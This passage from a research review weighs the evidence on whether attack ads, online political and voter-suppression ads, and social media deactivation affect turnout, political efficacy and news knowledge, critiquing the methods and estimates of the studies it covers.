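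This theory explains why a survey that adds up exposure over a whole campaign might find no effect. It also makes attack ads look less dangerous in the long run, because a person who stays home because of a late attack on their candidate may be just as ready to take part next time.

Kahn and Kenney (1999), in *Do Negative Campaigns Mobilize or Suppress Turnout?*, distinguish instead between legitimate criticism and mudslinging. They studied 30 Senate races in 1990, when there was no presidential election to affect the results. They coded 183 television ads and 2,400 newspaper articles for criticism of the candidates. Mudslinging is more subjective to judge, so they measured it through interviews with campaign managers, counting a campaign as mudslinging when the opposing manager described it in such terms unprompted. Of the managers whose opponents accused them of excessive negativity, 73%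 admitted that mudslinging was a main theme of their own campaign.

Among 2,256 survey respondents, people were more likely to report voting where ads and press coverage contained more criticism, and less likely where there was more mudslinging. By these estimates, someone with a 60% chance of voting in a clean race would have about a 53% chance in a race at the top of the mudslinging scale. The effects were concentrated among independents and people who were less interested in politics or less informed about it. Partisans and people with more political interest or knowledge barely reacted.

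The study has two weaknesses. Tone varied only between the 30 campaigns, so the 2,256 respondents provide much less information about tone than a sample of that size normally would. Kahn and Kenney also multiplied the share of negative content by campaign spending to capture how many people the ads reached, so their measure of negative ads may partly reflect the ordinary effect of an expensive campaign.

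Later tests of the distinction have produced conflicting results. In Lau and colleagues' summaries, a large survey from the 2000 election links personal attacks with lower intentions to vote and attacks on issues with higher ones, but the effects are tiny, at most 0.04 SD. But in an experiment by Brooks and Geer with 1,748 people, uncivil attacks by an invented candidate raised the intention to vote by 0.09 SD compared with positive ads, while civil ones lowered it by 0.04 SD.

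### Experiments with real votes and a longer follow-up

The original experiments could not show whether the effect lasted after participants left the laboratory. Clinton and Lapinski (2004) designed the experiment in *"Targeted" Advertising and Voter Turnout* to test this. They used a survey panel recruited by random telephone dialing, and more than 10,200 participants answered questions at home through a device attached to their television. During the 2000 presidential campaign, participants watched one or two real ads by Al Gore's or George W. Bush's side, or none, and rated how likely they were to vote. After the election, Clinton and Lapinski asked them whether they had voted.

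They found no sign of demobilization right after the ads. The group that saw a Gore attack and a Bush attack scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of likelihood to vote than the group that saw no ads. Independents, whom Ansolabehere and Iyengar had considered especially vulnerable, responded no differently from partisans. After the election, people who had seen only negative ads were about as likely to report voting as people who had seen none. Only the group that had seen one negative and one positive ad stood out, reporting slightly higher turnout.

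The trial had several weaknesses. A technical fault prevented 4,614 people in the first round from seeing any video, and Clinton and Lapinski used them as an unplanned comparison group. They also showed the ads openly in a political survey, while the earlier team had hidden theirs in the news. About 29% of participants skipped the follow-up, and 82% of the rest said they had voted, which is too high to be true.

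A more basic limit is that the comparison group was living through the same campaign and presumably saw plenty of attack ads on ordinary television. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one or two more ads, so it is not surprising that the effect did not last. Clinton and Lapinski conclude that a lasting effect would take more than two ads. Their result is good evidence against a strong, lasting effect from a single exposure, but not against a slow effect from hundreds.

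Field experiments use larger samples or official records instead of reported votes. During the 2004 campaign, Arceneaux and Nickerson had nonprofit groups deliver positive or negative messages to 6,206 young undecided voters in Minnesota and 63,354 minority voters in Los Angeles. Tone made almost no difference to turnout. The negative message raised it more than the positive one by 0.01 SD in Minnesota and 0.004 SD in Los Angeles. A gap of five points would almost certainly have shown up in samples of that size.

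In *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout*, Barton, Castillo and Petrie worked with two Democratic candidates for a county legislature in 2010. In June, the candidates sent some of their party's voters a letter about the candidate's qualifications and others a letter about the opponent's faults, while a third group received nothing. According to official records, turnout in November was 3.8 percentage points higher among people sent the negative letter than among those sent the positive one. As a check, the researchers compared the same groups' turnout in four earlier elections and found no difference.

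The turnout gap between the two letter groups came at least partly from the positive letter lowering turnout, so it does not show that negativity mobilizes voters. In one district, turnout in the group without letters was between that of the two letter groups, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the other district, the negative letter made no difference, and the positive letter significantly lowered turnout. Most experiments on ad tone compare negative ads with positive ones, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Some of the five-point fall of 1994, for example, might have come from positive ads raising people's intention to vote.

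### Pooling 111 studies

Because so many results conflicted, Lau and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of all the studies on a question. Their earlier one, in 1999, had covered 52 studies, but by mid-2006 there were 111, with 294 relevant findings. Researchers often don't publish null results, which can make published effects look larger than the true ones, so the team wrote to about 275 scholars asking for unpublished work.

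They then converted the findings to one scale. For simple experiments, they divided the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation. For studies that used regression, they applied the formula *d* = 2*t*/√*df*, where *t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error and *df* is roughly the number of cases minus the number of quantities the model estimates. When *t* = 2, *d* is 0.20 if *df* is 400, but only 0.04 if *df* is 10,000.

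Next they averaged the findings, weighting each by its number of cases. Finally they corrected for unreliable measurement. Noise in a scale makes effects in SD look smaller than they are, so the usual correction is to divide the observed effect by the square root of the scale's reliability. With a reliability of 0.7, an observed fall of 0.03 SD becomes about 0.036 SD.

The table gives the fully adjusted averages. The intervals are approximate because they come from rounded standard errors. A negative number means people exposed to more negative campaigning scored lower.

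| Outcome | Average effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended turnout | −0.02 | −0.06 to +0.02 | 21 |
| Actual turnout | +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.05 | 36 |
| Political efficacy | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.02 | 21 |
| Trust in government | −0.07 | −0.11 to −0.03 | 11 |
| Public mood | −0.04 | −0.16 to +0.08 | 10 |

The findings on turnout give no general support to the idea that attack advertising demobilizes voters. Lau and colleagues combined all 57 findings and got an adjusted average of +0.02 SD, which was not significantly different from zero. They regard even the statistically significant rise in actual turnout, 0.03 SD, as too small to matter in practice. That may be a little dismissive, because if 60% of people vote, a rise of that size is about 1.5 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. However, the "actual" turnout category includes many surveys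 in which people merely reported having voted.

Lau and colleagues checked whether a few large studies, or repeated analyses of the same elections, had produced these averages. They merged findings that came from the same data and reduced the weight of the largest samples, and the results for turnout and efficacy hardly changed.

A harder problem is that converting the results to standard deviations doesn't make them comparable. The original experiments, which found a fall of about five points, count as −0.10 SD. The same team's analysis of the Senate races counts as −1.27 SD, although the gap it first found was also about five points. Each individual either votes or doesn't, so turnout varies a lot between individuals, and five points is a small part of that variation. Average turnout varies much less between states, so the same gap is large by comparison. An average of such numbers doesn't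 correspond to any particular change in turnout. Weighting by number of cases keeps the 34 Senate races from distorting the average, but only by giving them almost no influence.

Pooling also cannot remove a bias that many of the studies share. Surveys carry a lot of weight because their samples are large, but researchers who use them are the most likely to mistake the habits of politically alert people for an effect of ads. Experiments found more harmful effects than surveys did. Definitions of negative advertising, and what it was compared with, also varied across the studies because Lau and colleagues generally accepted each researcher's own definition. Still, they found no differences by type of ad, audience, medium or research design that consistently changed the result for turnout. There was a hint in nine studies that attacks raise turnout among partisans and lower it among independents,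 but it was not statistically significant.

### Turnout studies since 2007

Newer work has not settled the direction of the effect either. In *Disentangling the Effects of Ad Tone on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice*, Gordon, Lovett and colleagues (2023) studied the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. Campaigns tend to run positive and negative ads in the same places, which they choose strategically, so simple comparisons between markets are misleading. Gordon and colleagues used a large set of instrumental variables and machine learning to address this. They found that positive ads raised turnout, while negative ads mainly shifted votes from one candidate to the other.

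That contradicts one finding of the meta-analysis by Lau and colleagues, which found no reliable evidence that attacks win votes. It does not support the demobilization theory, however. If a campaign replaces its positive ads with attacks, turnout will be lower than it could have been because fewer people were encouraged to vote, not because the attacks drove anyone away. The distinction matters for research on whether media wear down civic agency, because only active discouragement suggests that people have become less ready to take part.

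Nearly all of this research concerns the United States, where television ads dominate campaigns. Maier and colleagues studied 13 German state elections from 2021 to 2024. After each election, they asked constituency candidates how much mutual attacks had characterized the campaign, how often they had attacked opponents and how often opponents had attacked them. The researchers averaged the answers in each of 768 constituencies and compared them with official turnout, controlling for turnout at the previous election, the closeness of the race and several other factors. Predicted turnout was 2.5 percentage points higher in the most negative constituencies than in the least negative when negativity was measured by the general tone of the campaign, and 3.3 points higher when it was measured by attacks by the local candidates.

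These are associations, and the local one is fragile. When Maier and colleagues kept only constituencies where at least two candidates had answered, the link with local attacks was no longer significant, though the difference for general tone grew to 4.1 points. The candidates also answered after the vote, so those who had a lively, high-turnout contest may have remembered it as nastier. A local controversy could also provoke attacks and bring out voters without either causing the other. Still, the study makes a large demobilizing effect in Germany look unlikely, because some unmeasured factor would have to be masking it.

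Researchers are still testing whether partisans and independents react differently to attacks. *Who Turns Out When Campaigns Turn Negative?*, a conference paper from April 2026, uses a survey experiment in the 2025 Virginia governor's race to examine whether attacks mobilize partisans and demobilize independents in a polarized electorate. Trials with online ads, including some designed to suppress votes, provide separate evidence.

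### Lower efficacy with steady turnout

The findings on efficacy are more consistent than those on turnout. Nearly all show a decline, and the average effect, −0.04 SD, is clearly different from zero but very small. It would move a person from the middle of the population to just above the 48th percentile. A single trial with 1,000 people in each group would probably miss an effect this small, so it took a meta-analysis to establish it.

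The averages for efficacy and turnout come from different studies with different participants, which may partly explain how people could feel less able to influence politics yet vote as much as before. But the pattern also appears within single studies. In a survey of 290 people during Virginia's 1997 race for governor, summarized by Lau and colleagues, respondents estimated to have seen more negative ads were more likely to report voting (0.24 SD) and had slightly lower internal efficacy (−0.05 SD). In a 1998 Massachusetts experiment, attack ads raised the intention to vote in the general election and slightly lowered both kinds of efficacy.

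Attacks may raise the stakes of an election while lowering people's opinion of politics, and these effects could cancel out in turnout. Habit and duty also keep people voting when they expect little from it. Even without these explanations, the fall in efficacy might be too small to detect in turnout. If a fall of one SD in efficacy lowered turnout by ten percentage points, a figure chosen only for illustration, a fall of 0.04 SD would lower it by 0.4 points. The interval around the pooled estimate for actual turnout extends about one point on each side, so a campaign's other effects could easily hide a loss that small.

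Steady turnout is therefore poor evidence that attack ads leave civic agency intact. The fall in efficacy doesn't prove damage either, because some attacks are accurate and part of the discouragement may be justified. Lau and colleagues add that the fall may come more from press coverage of negative ads than from the ads themselves.

They also report that efficacy, trust and satisfaction with government fell further when people saw more negative ads. This is the closest the literature comes to evidence of a cumulative effect, but it relies on comparing studies that showed different numbers of ads. Those studies also differed in other ways, and the number of ads was not randomly assigned across them. In experiments, people who see more ads usually see them in one sitting. Ten ads in an hour may irritate people in a way that ten ads over two months do not, or people may get used to attacks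 and stop reacting to them.

Whether the losses add up depends mostly on how much people recover between campaigns. If each campaign lowered efficacy by 0.04 SD and nobody ever recovered, ten campaigns would lower it by 0.4 SD, a substantial decline. If people regained half of the accumulated loss before the next campaign, the total would never exceed 0.08 SD. The pooled studies do not estimate the rate of recovery. Measuring it requires surveying the same people before, during and well after a negative campaign.

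## Digital campaign ads: randomized trials and tracked exposure

Most experiments on television attack ads showed people only one or two ads, which reveals little about the effect of a whole campaign. Online advertising allows a more realistic test because an advertiser or platform can withhold ads from randomly chosen people for weeks or months, and researchers can then check official records to see whether those people voted. Two large trials like this took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Neither focused on ads meant to keep people from voting. The main evidence on those ads comes from a study that tracked what people saw in 2016 but did not randomly assign who saw the ads.

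### Eight months of ads against Trump

In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023), Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues studied an $8.9 million campaign by Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit that wanted to turn voters in five closely contested states against Donald Trump and toward Joe Biden. In February 2020, Acronym randomly set aside a control group that would never see its ads. It then targeted other voters who seemed persuadable and whose turnout was uncertain. Most of them had little interest in politics or little education. Facebook matched about 60% of the target group to accounts, and the average matched person received 754 ads over eight months. Many of the ads were news articles that Acronym paid to promote.

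The researchers compared turnout among 1.71 million targeted voters and 288,000 in the control group. They had to leave out everyone over 55 because Acronym had not kept a full list of the people it targeted, and the one list an employee happened to save covered only younger voters.

Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the targeted group. The 95% confidence interval, from a fall of 0.30 points to a rise of 0.17, is much narrower than most in this field. These figures cover everyone Acronym tried to reach, including the people Facebook could not match. If only 60% saw the ads, the effect on them would be about 1.7 times as large, so a fall of more than half a point would still be unlikely.

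As with attack ads on television, an average near zero can hide opposite effects. If ads bring four in every thousand Biden supporters to the polls and keep four in every thousand Trump supporters at home, average turnout doesn't change. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern by dividing voters into four similar-sized groups, based on a score estimating their support for Trump. From the strongest Biden leaners to the strongest Trump leaners, the estimated effects on turnout were +0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 percentage points. These average −0.05, close to the overall result.

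The 0.7-point difference between the two outer groups was statistically significant (P = 0.036), but the fall among Trump leaners was not. The standard error of that fall was about as large as the estimate, so the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 0.9 points to a rise of 0.3. The trial is therefore better evidence that the ads affected turnout differently in the two groups than that they reduced anyone's turnout.

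Even the evidence for a gap is less firm than it looks. The researchers originally planned to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans, but party registration was missing for 72% of the sample. They switched to the Trump-support score after seeing early-voting data but before seeing final turnout. Early voting is also where the gap was widest, at a full point.

If some Trump leaners did stay home, the ads may have lowered their opinion of Trump or only dampened their enthusiasm. The 2020 voting records cannot show which of these happened or whether any effect lasted.

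As in Clinton and Lapinski's experiment, the control group lived through the same campaign as the treatment group. According to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Acronym accounted for only 0.68% of Facebook spending on federal races nationwide during those months. Its share of what the targeted voters saw was presumably larger. Still, the trial would not detect any discouragement caused by the campaign as a whole.

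### Six weeks without political ads

A platform can test more of the campaign because it controls every advertiser's access to its users. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen users with ordinary ads for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The trial covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including the control groups. Participants knew that their feeds might change but not that the study concerned ads. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research and paid for it but could not block publication.

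The median Facebook user in the control group saw nine political ads a week. The average was 23 because a small minority saw far more. Campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. Of the presidential ads on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade.

The table shows the effect of seeing political ads, so its signs are the reverse of those for removing them. The first four rows are in standard deviations (SD) and the last two in percentage points. The Instagram intervals are approximate because they come from rounded standard errors in the working paper by Allcott and colleagues (2025).

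| Outcome | Facebook (95% interval) | Instagram (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge | +0.010 (−0.031 to +0.050) | +0.024 (−0.009 to +0.057) |
| Perceived legitimacy of elections | +0.013 (−0.025 to +0.052) | −0.009 (−0.042 to +0.024) |
| Reported participation other than voting | +0.001 (−0.031 to +0.033) | −0.004 (−0.035 to +0.027) |
| Engagement with political posts | −0.020 (−0.036 to −0.005) | −0.004 (−0.024 to +0.016) |
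| Self-reported turnout | +1.2 (−0.2 to +2.7) | +0.5 (−0.7 to +1.7) |
| Validated turnout | −0.9 (−3.2 to +1.3) | +0.2 (−1.8 to +2.2) |

Only one interval in the table excludes zero. Facebook users who saw political ads engaged slightly less with other political content, such as politicians' posts. But the trial had nine main outcomes and 40 secondary ones, so a few would look significant by chance. This result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers also detected no effect on polarization or on opinions of Trump.

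These results are stronger evidence against demobilization when turnout is measured by self-reports than by official records. Self-reports exclude a fall in turnout of more than about 0.7 percentage points on either platform. (The article gives this limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but the figure is a proportion, so it means 0.69 points.) The official records are much less precise. For Facebook users who identify with or lean toward a party, they are consistent with a fall of up to 3.2 points. On Facebook, the estimates from the two measures have opposite signs, though the difference between them is not statistically significant.

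Allcott and colleagues count their results as evidence against the idea that political ads demobilize people. The results do seem to count against a large effect from the ads that ordinary campaigns ran in those six weeks. But a fall of one or two points in validated turnout remains quite possible and would matter in a close election.

The sample is another limitation. Fewer than 0.3% of the Facebook users whom Meta invited joined the study, and about four in five participants had voted in 2016. The researchers weighted participants to resemble Facebook's users in party, race and education, but people who are drifting away from politics may be the least likely to accept an invitation.

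The trial is an especially weak test for a slow effect because it took ads away from people who had already seen years of them. If those ads had discouraged some users, six weeks without ads might do little to restore their confidence, and the two groups would look alike even though the ads had done harm.

### Ads meant to keep people from voting

In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, ran a Facebook ad that appeared to come from a Black community group. The ad told readers that nobody represented Black people and that they should boycott the election. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) examines who saw ads like this and whether they voted.

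For the six weeks before the election, about 13,500 people, broadly representative of American adults, ran a tool that worked like an ad blocker but recorded ads instead of hiding them. The team used a list of typical terms and checks by human coders to identify 59,771 suppression ads on Facebook, or four to five per participant. None of the sponsors had reported their campaigns to the federal authorities.

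The team counted four kinds of ad as suppression:

- calls to boycott the election
- deception, such as false information about how to vote
- promotion of a third-party candidate
- attacks on a candidate from the voter's own side

These categories threaten civic agency in different ways. Someone who believes a false claim that people can vote from home loses their vote but feels as capable as before. The boycott ads attacked external efficacy by telling Black voters that no candidate would represent them. A boycott was the most common message, according to the alumni magazine On Wisconsin. Boycotting can be a genuine political act, but here a foreign agency was posing as the community it wanted to silence. The last two categories are more doubtful threats. Promoting a third party is ordinary campaigning, and voters it persuades may still turn out.

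Non-White people in majority non-White counties of closely contested states received the most suppression ads. The pattern remained after Kim and colleagues controlled for income, education and party, although the evidence for this combination of race and place was modest (P = 0.04). They did not find the pattern for other political ads.

### Making exposed and unexposed people comparable

People who saw suppression ads differed from those who did not, so a raw comparison of turnout would be misleading. Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing, which weights unexposed people so that, as a group, they resemble the exposed.

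Suppose half of the exposed group is non-White, compared with a quarter of the unexposed group. Giving each non-White member of the unexposed group a weight of 2, and each White member a weight of two-thirds, makes that group half non-White too. If 60% of its non-White members and 72% of its White members voted, weighting lowers its turnout from 69% to 66%. If turnout in the exposed group is 65%, the gap shrinks from four percentage points to one. An algorithm can balance many characteristics at once while keeping the weights as equal as possible. Kim and colleagues balanced 35 characteristics, including race, income, education, party, candidate preferences and voting history.

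After balancing, turnout was 65.89% in the exposed group and 67.75% in the unexposed group. The 1.86-point gap was statistically significant, and the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 3.2 points.

Weighting can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. Advertisers don't choose their targets at random, which could bias the results even if Kim and colleagues are right that their design avoids self-selection because people see an ad only if an advertiser targets them. Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio that the sponsors went after "weaker links" in the Democratic Party, and UW–Madison quotes Kim as saying that the messages were designed for communities that already distrusted government and elections. These people might well have stayed home even without the ads. Party and candidate preference capture some of this, but two people who both prefer Hillary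 Clinton can differ greatly in how motivated they are to vote for her.

As a check, the team tested whether exposure in 2016 predicted turnout in 2012, which it could not have caused, and found little sign of a link. This makes a lasting difference between the groups less likely, but it does little to rule out disappointment specific to 2016.

The result also depends on the comparison group, which included both people who had seen other political ads and people who had seen none. When Kim and colleagues compared the exposed group with each of these separately, neither difference was significant, though the smaller groups made the estimates less precise. Ordinary political ads were associated with higher turnout, so part of the 1.86-point difference may reflect encouragement that the exposed group missed. Comparisons of negative with positive ads have the same ambiguity.

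The team also used a statistical model to estimate turnout for participants who did not match a voter file. The published effect size implies that turnout varied less across participants than it would in yes-or-no records, which suggests that the analysis used estimated probabilities of voting. With yes-or-no records, a sample of this size would give an interval of at least two points on either side of the estimate, enough to include zero. The real uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the reported interval suggests.

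### The estimate of 4.7 million lost votes

Kim and colleagues write that the gap amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally, and the university and several news reports repeated the number. Dividing 4.7 million by 1.86% gives about 250 million, roughly the adult population of the United States in 2016, so the calculation treats every adult as having seen a suppression ad.

The correct estimate is the effect multiplied by the number of people exposed. If half of all adults saw such an ad, the loss would be about 2.3 million votes, and if a tenth did, it would be about 470,000. These figures still assume that the ads caused the whole turnout gap. The article also compares its estimate with a margin of 4.9 million votes between Clinton and Trump, but Clinton's lead in the popular vote was about 2.9 million. The larger number seems to come from applying a percentage of votes cast to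 the whole adult population. The 4.7 million figure is best ignored, but the turnout gap behind it is worth taking seriously.

### Harm to a small group

Kim, who also worked on the Meta trial, and colleagues argue that studies of average effects overlook the people whom suppression campaigns target. Suppose an ad reaches 2% of voters and lowers their turnout by ten percentage points. Average turnout would fall by only 0.2 points, which is well within the confidence intervals of both 2020 trials. In an electorate of 150 million, that would still be 300,000 fewer people voting, perhaps concentrated in a few communities.

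Subgroup analysis is the obvious remedy, but the samples quickly become too small. In the Meta trial, Allcott and colleagues separately examined Black and Hispanic users who were likely to see many political ads. On Facebook, removing the ads raised this group's self-reported turnout by an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval from about −2.1 to 4.1. The ads could therefore have lowered the group's turnout by up to four points without the trial detecting it. Estimates would be even less precise for a much smaller group, such as non-White residents of particular counties in particular states.

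Kim and colleagues found that exposure was associated with turnout 17.3 points lower among non-White people in majority-minority counties of closely contested states. That is more than three times the fall in voting intentions in the original laboratory experiments on attack ads. The researchers acknowledge that some of their subgroup estimates are imprecise, and the largest estimates from small groups tend to be exaggerated when they are singled out. News coverage also cited a figure of 14.2 points, which compares exposed non-White people in those counties with unexposed White people elsewhere. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the ads, because the overall turnout gap between White and non-White Americans in 2016 was already about 12 points.

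The Acronym trial is another reason for caution. Hundreds of ads per person lowered turnout among Trump leaners by perhaps 0.3 points, while a handful of suppression ads apparently lowered it by several times as much. Precise targeting could explain some of the difference. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which targeting by issue made ads about 70% more persuasive, but that would raise 0.3 points only to 0.5, which is far below 17. Aggarwal and colleagues also consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads could have changed the 2016 result through turnout.

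The comparison is imperfect because Acronym's ads criticized a candidate and never told anyone to stay home, whereas a false voting instruction has to work only once. Kim and colleagues also covered every undisclosed sponsor they could find, not just the Russian one. The studies don't contradict each other, since the 2016 estimate is within the range consistent with the official records in the Meta trial. A modest effect of suppression ads is plausible, but confirming it would take random assignment. It would be unethical for researchers to show people ads that trick them out of voting, but a platform could remove such ads from randomly chosen feeds.

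None of the three studies reports measuring internal or external efficacy. The closest measure is the Meta trial's index of perceived legitimacy, which included questions about whether elections are free of fraud and whether all adults have an equal opportunity to vote. People can think an election is fair and still believe that politicians ignore them. If the trial had included an efficacy scale with similar precision, its margin of error would have been about 0.04 SD on Facebook, the same size as the average fall in efficacy that Lau and colleagues found for negative campaigning. The trial could easily have missed an effect that small, even with nearly 37,000 Facebook users.

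## Paying people to leave social media

Political ads are a small part of what people see on Facebook or Instagram. To measure the effect of a whole platform, researchers run deactivation experiments, in which they pay randomly chosen users to stop using it for a time and compare them with users who stay on it. Nearly everyone who wants a Facebook account already has one, so paying users to leave is more practical than finding people who have never used Facebook.

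Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran the largest such trial, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, as part of the same collaboration with Meta that produced the ad trial. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest, the comparison group, $25 to stay away for one week. The comparison group came back on September 30, so only the first group was being paid to stay away during the last five weeks of the campaign.

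The comparison group took a short break so that the two groups' experiences would differ only in the length of the break and the pay. If the comparison group had been asked to do nothing, people asked to quit might have been more likely to leave the study, or might have tried harder to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Between 86% and 91% of each group completed the post-election survey, and the response rate was about two percentage points higher in the paid group.

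### Adjusting for people who logged back in

Participants could return to the platform at any time if they were willing to lose the money, and some did. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the paid group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the comparison group.

Dropping the people who returned would not solve the problem, because people who log back in during an election campaign may well be unusually interested in politics. Without them, the paid group would look less politically active even if leaving had no effect.

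Allcott and colleagues instead used random assignment as an instrumental variable, the same method that the original attack-ad team used in its reply to Wattenberg and Brians. They gave each participant a score for staying away:

*D* = (*U*<sub>C</sub> − *U*) / *U*<sub>C</sub>

Here *U* is the share of days that person used the platform, and *U*<sub>C</sub> is the average share in the comparison group. Someone who never logged in scores 1, and someone who logged in at the comparison group's average rate scores 0. The comparison group therefore averages 0, and the paid group averages about (0.90 − 0.15) / 0.90, or 0.83.

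Leaving aside control variables, the estimated effect of leaving is the gap in outcomes between the two groups divided by the gap in their average scores. If the outcomes differ by 0.139 SD and the average scores by 0.83, the estimate is 0.139 / 0.83, or 0.167 SD. This calculation treats a person who came back on half the days as half treated. It also assumes that the money affected people's politics only by keeping them off the platform. The estimate applies to people whom $150 persuaded to leave, and people who would have ignored the offer might react differently to leaving.

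### Less participation but similar turnout

The study measured participation by counting six self-reported activities: attending a protest or rally, giving money, signing an online petition, trying to convince someone how to vote, posting about politics and talking about politics with someone they knew. Leaving Facebook lowered this index by 0.167 SD, and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.090 SD, so access to the platforms raised participation over those five weeks.

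Most of the fall in participation came from online posts and petitions. Part of that fall is almost automatic, because people cannot post on an account they have closed or sign a petition they never see. The result is therefore better evidence that the platforms make it easy to participate than that leaving them made people less willing to participate. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues described earlier, removing only political ads had no detectable effect on participation, so the fall presumably came from losing the rest of the platform.

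Voting, which doesn't require a social media account, hardly changed. For both platforms, the confidence intervals for self-reported turnout exclude effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. There was also no significant effect on validated turnout or on donations, whether people reported them or the researchers found them in public records.

The researchers also checked whether people who skipped the final survey could explain the results. To estimate the worst-case bias from missing answers, they removed the highest or lowest scorers from the group with the better response rate until the two rates matched. Even then, participation fell on both platforms.

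People who left Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower on a quiz about recent news. They were less likely to know, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation (0.042 SD), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The study's eight primary outcomes did not include efficacy. The nearest measure was again the perceived legitimacy of elections, and the confidence intervals exclude average effects on it larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Among heavier Facebook users, though, leaving raised perceived legitimacy, and it lowered participation more than it did among lighter users. These results come from one of many subgroup comparisons and need to be replicated. If they replicate, Facebook was making its heavier users both more politically active and more doubtful about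 elections.

### Trials in other countries and on other platforms

An earlier trial, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), found a larger loss of knowledge. Facebook users were paid to leave for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and their news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. Later researchers describe their political engagement as lower too, although "engagement" is a looser term than participation and can include just following the news.

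The only trial with a measure close to efficacy took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) had users leave Facebook for the week around the 2019 commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. It found suggestive evidence that leaving increased political disaffection, a mixture of apathy, skepticism and cynicism. If so, Facebook had been making people less alienated from politics. But the researchers had little confidence in some of the questions, and the final sample was only about 350 people, according to Tech Policy Press. The trial also recruited only people who followed at least one news or political page, so the result may not apply to users who see little politics.

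Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker repeated the Bosnian study's design in Cyprus (*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, 2023). They did not replicate its main finding, that leaving Facebook worsened attitudes toward other ethnic groups. Leaving may have reduced news knowledge, but only among the 2021 participants.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial run in France during the 2022 presidential election. The researchers offered about half of 2,246 Facebook users €80 to leave for roughly three weeks. The offer lowered knowledge of political news by 0.07 SD but did not change knowledge of sports and entertainment. Only about 36% of the paid group said they had stayed off their feed completely, and the researchers did not scale up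 their estimate to account for this. If the offer halved Facebook use, for instance, the effect of leaving completely would be about 0.14 SD.

Giving up WhatsApp entirely raises ethical and practical problems in countries where people rely on it, so researchers there have tested partial breaks. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues) reports a trial in which users avoided images and videos on WhatsApp during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Participants remembered fewer false rumors but were no better at judging what was true. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trials run in India, South Africa and Brazil in 2024. Some participants avoided images and videos, and others limited themselves to a few minutes of WhatsApp a day. They saw less misinformation and less real news, and their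 political attitudes did not change.

The table shows the effects of leaving or cutting back. A dash means that the outcome is not among the trial's main results.

| Trial | Time away | Participants | Participation | Efficacy | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2018, Facebook | 4 weeks | 2,897 | Lower political engagement | – | −0.19 SD (news) |
| Bosnia, 2019, Facebook | 1 week | 556 randomized | – | Possible rise in disaffection | Lower (news) |
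| US, 2020, Facebook | 6 weeks, against 1 | 19,857 | −0.167 SD, no clear effect on turnout | – | −0.098 SD (news), no clear effect overall |
| US, 2020, Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 | 15,585 | −0.090 SD, no clear effect on turnout | – | No clear effect overall |
| Cyprus, Facebook | 1 week | Users in a divided society | – | – | Possibly lower in one subsample |
| France, 2022, Facebook | About 3 weeks | 2,246 | – | – | −0.07 SD (political news) |
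| Brazil, 2022, WhatsApp images and videos | Weeks before the election | WhatsApp users | – | – | Fewer rumors recalled, accuracy unchanged |
| India, South Africa and Brazil, 2024, WhatsApp | 4 weeks, against 3 days | 2,220 | – | – | Less news recalled, accuracy unchanged |

The loss of news knowledge is the most consistent result. When Arceneaux and colleagues pooled their trial with earlier ones, the average fall was 0.09 SD. Their explanation is that people who leave social media miss news they would have seen without looking for it, such as friends' posts about an election. People who cut back on WhatsApp also saw less news, even though WhatsApp spreads information through chats rather than a recommender system. Some of Facebook's benefit may therefore come from connecting people, which a differently designed feed could preserve.

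The evidence on efficacy is much thinner, and forthcoming work may not add to it. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, a December 2025 plan for a two-week trial with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries, does not list efficacy among its main outcomes, which are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being. Zengin observed 4,278 people in a two-week Facebook trial before the 2024 US election and reports mostly null effects in *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*.

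### Two weeks without a chatbot

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the design to chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They asked 306 regular ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and another 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

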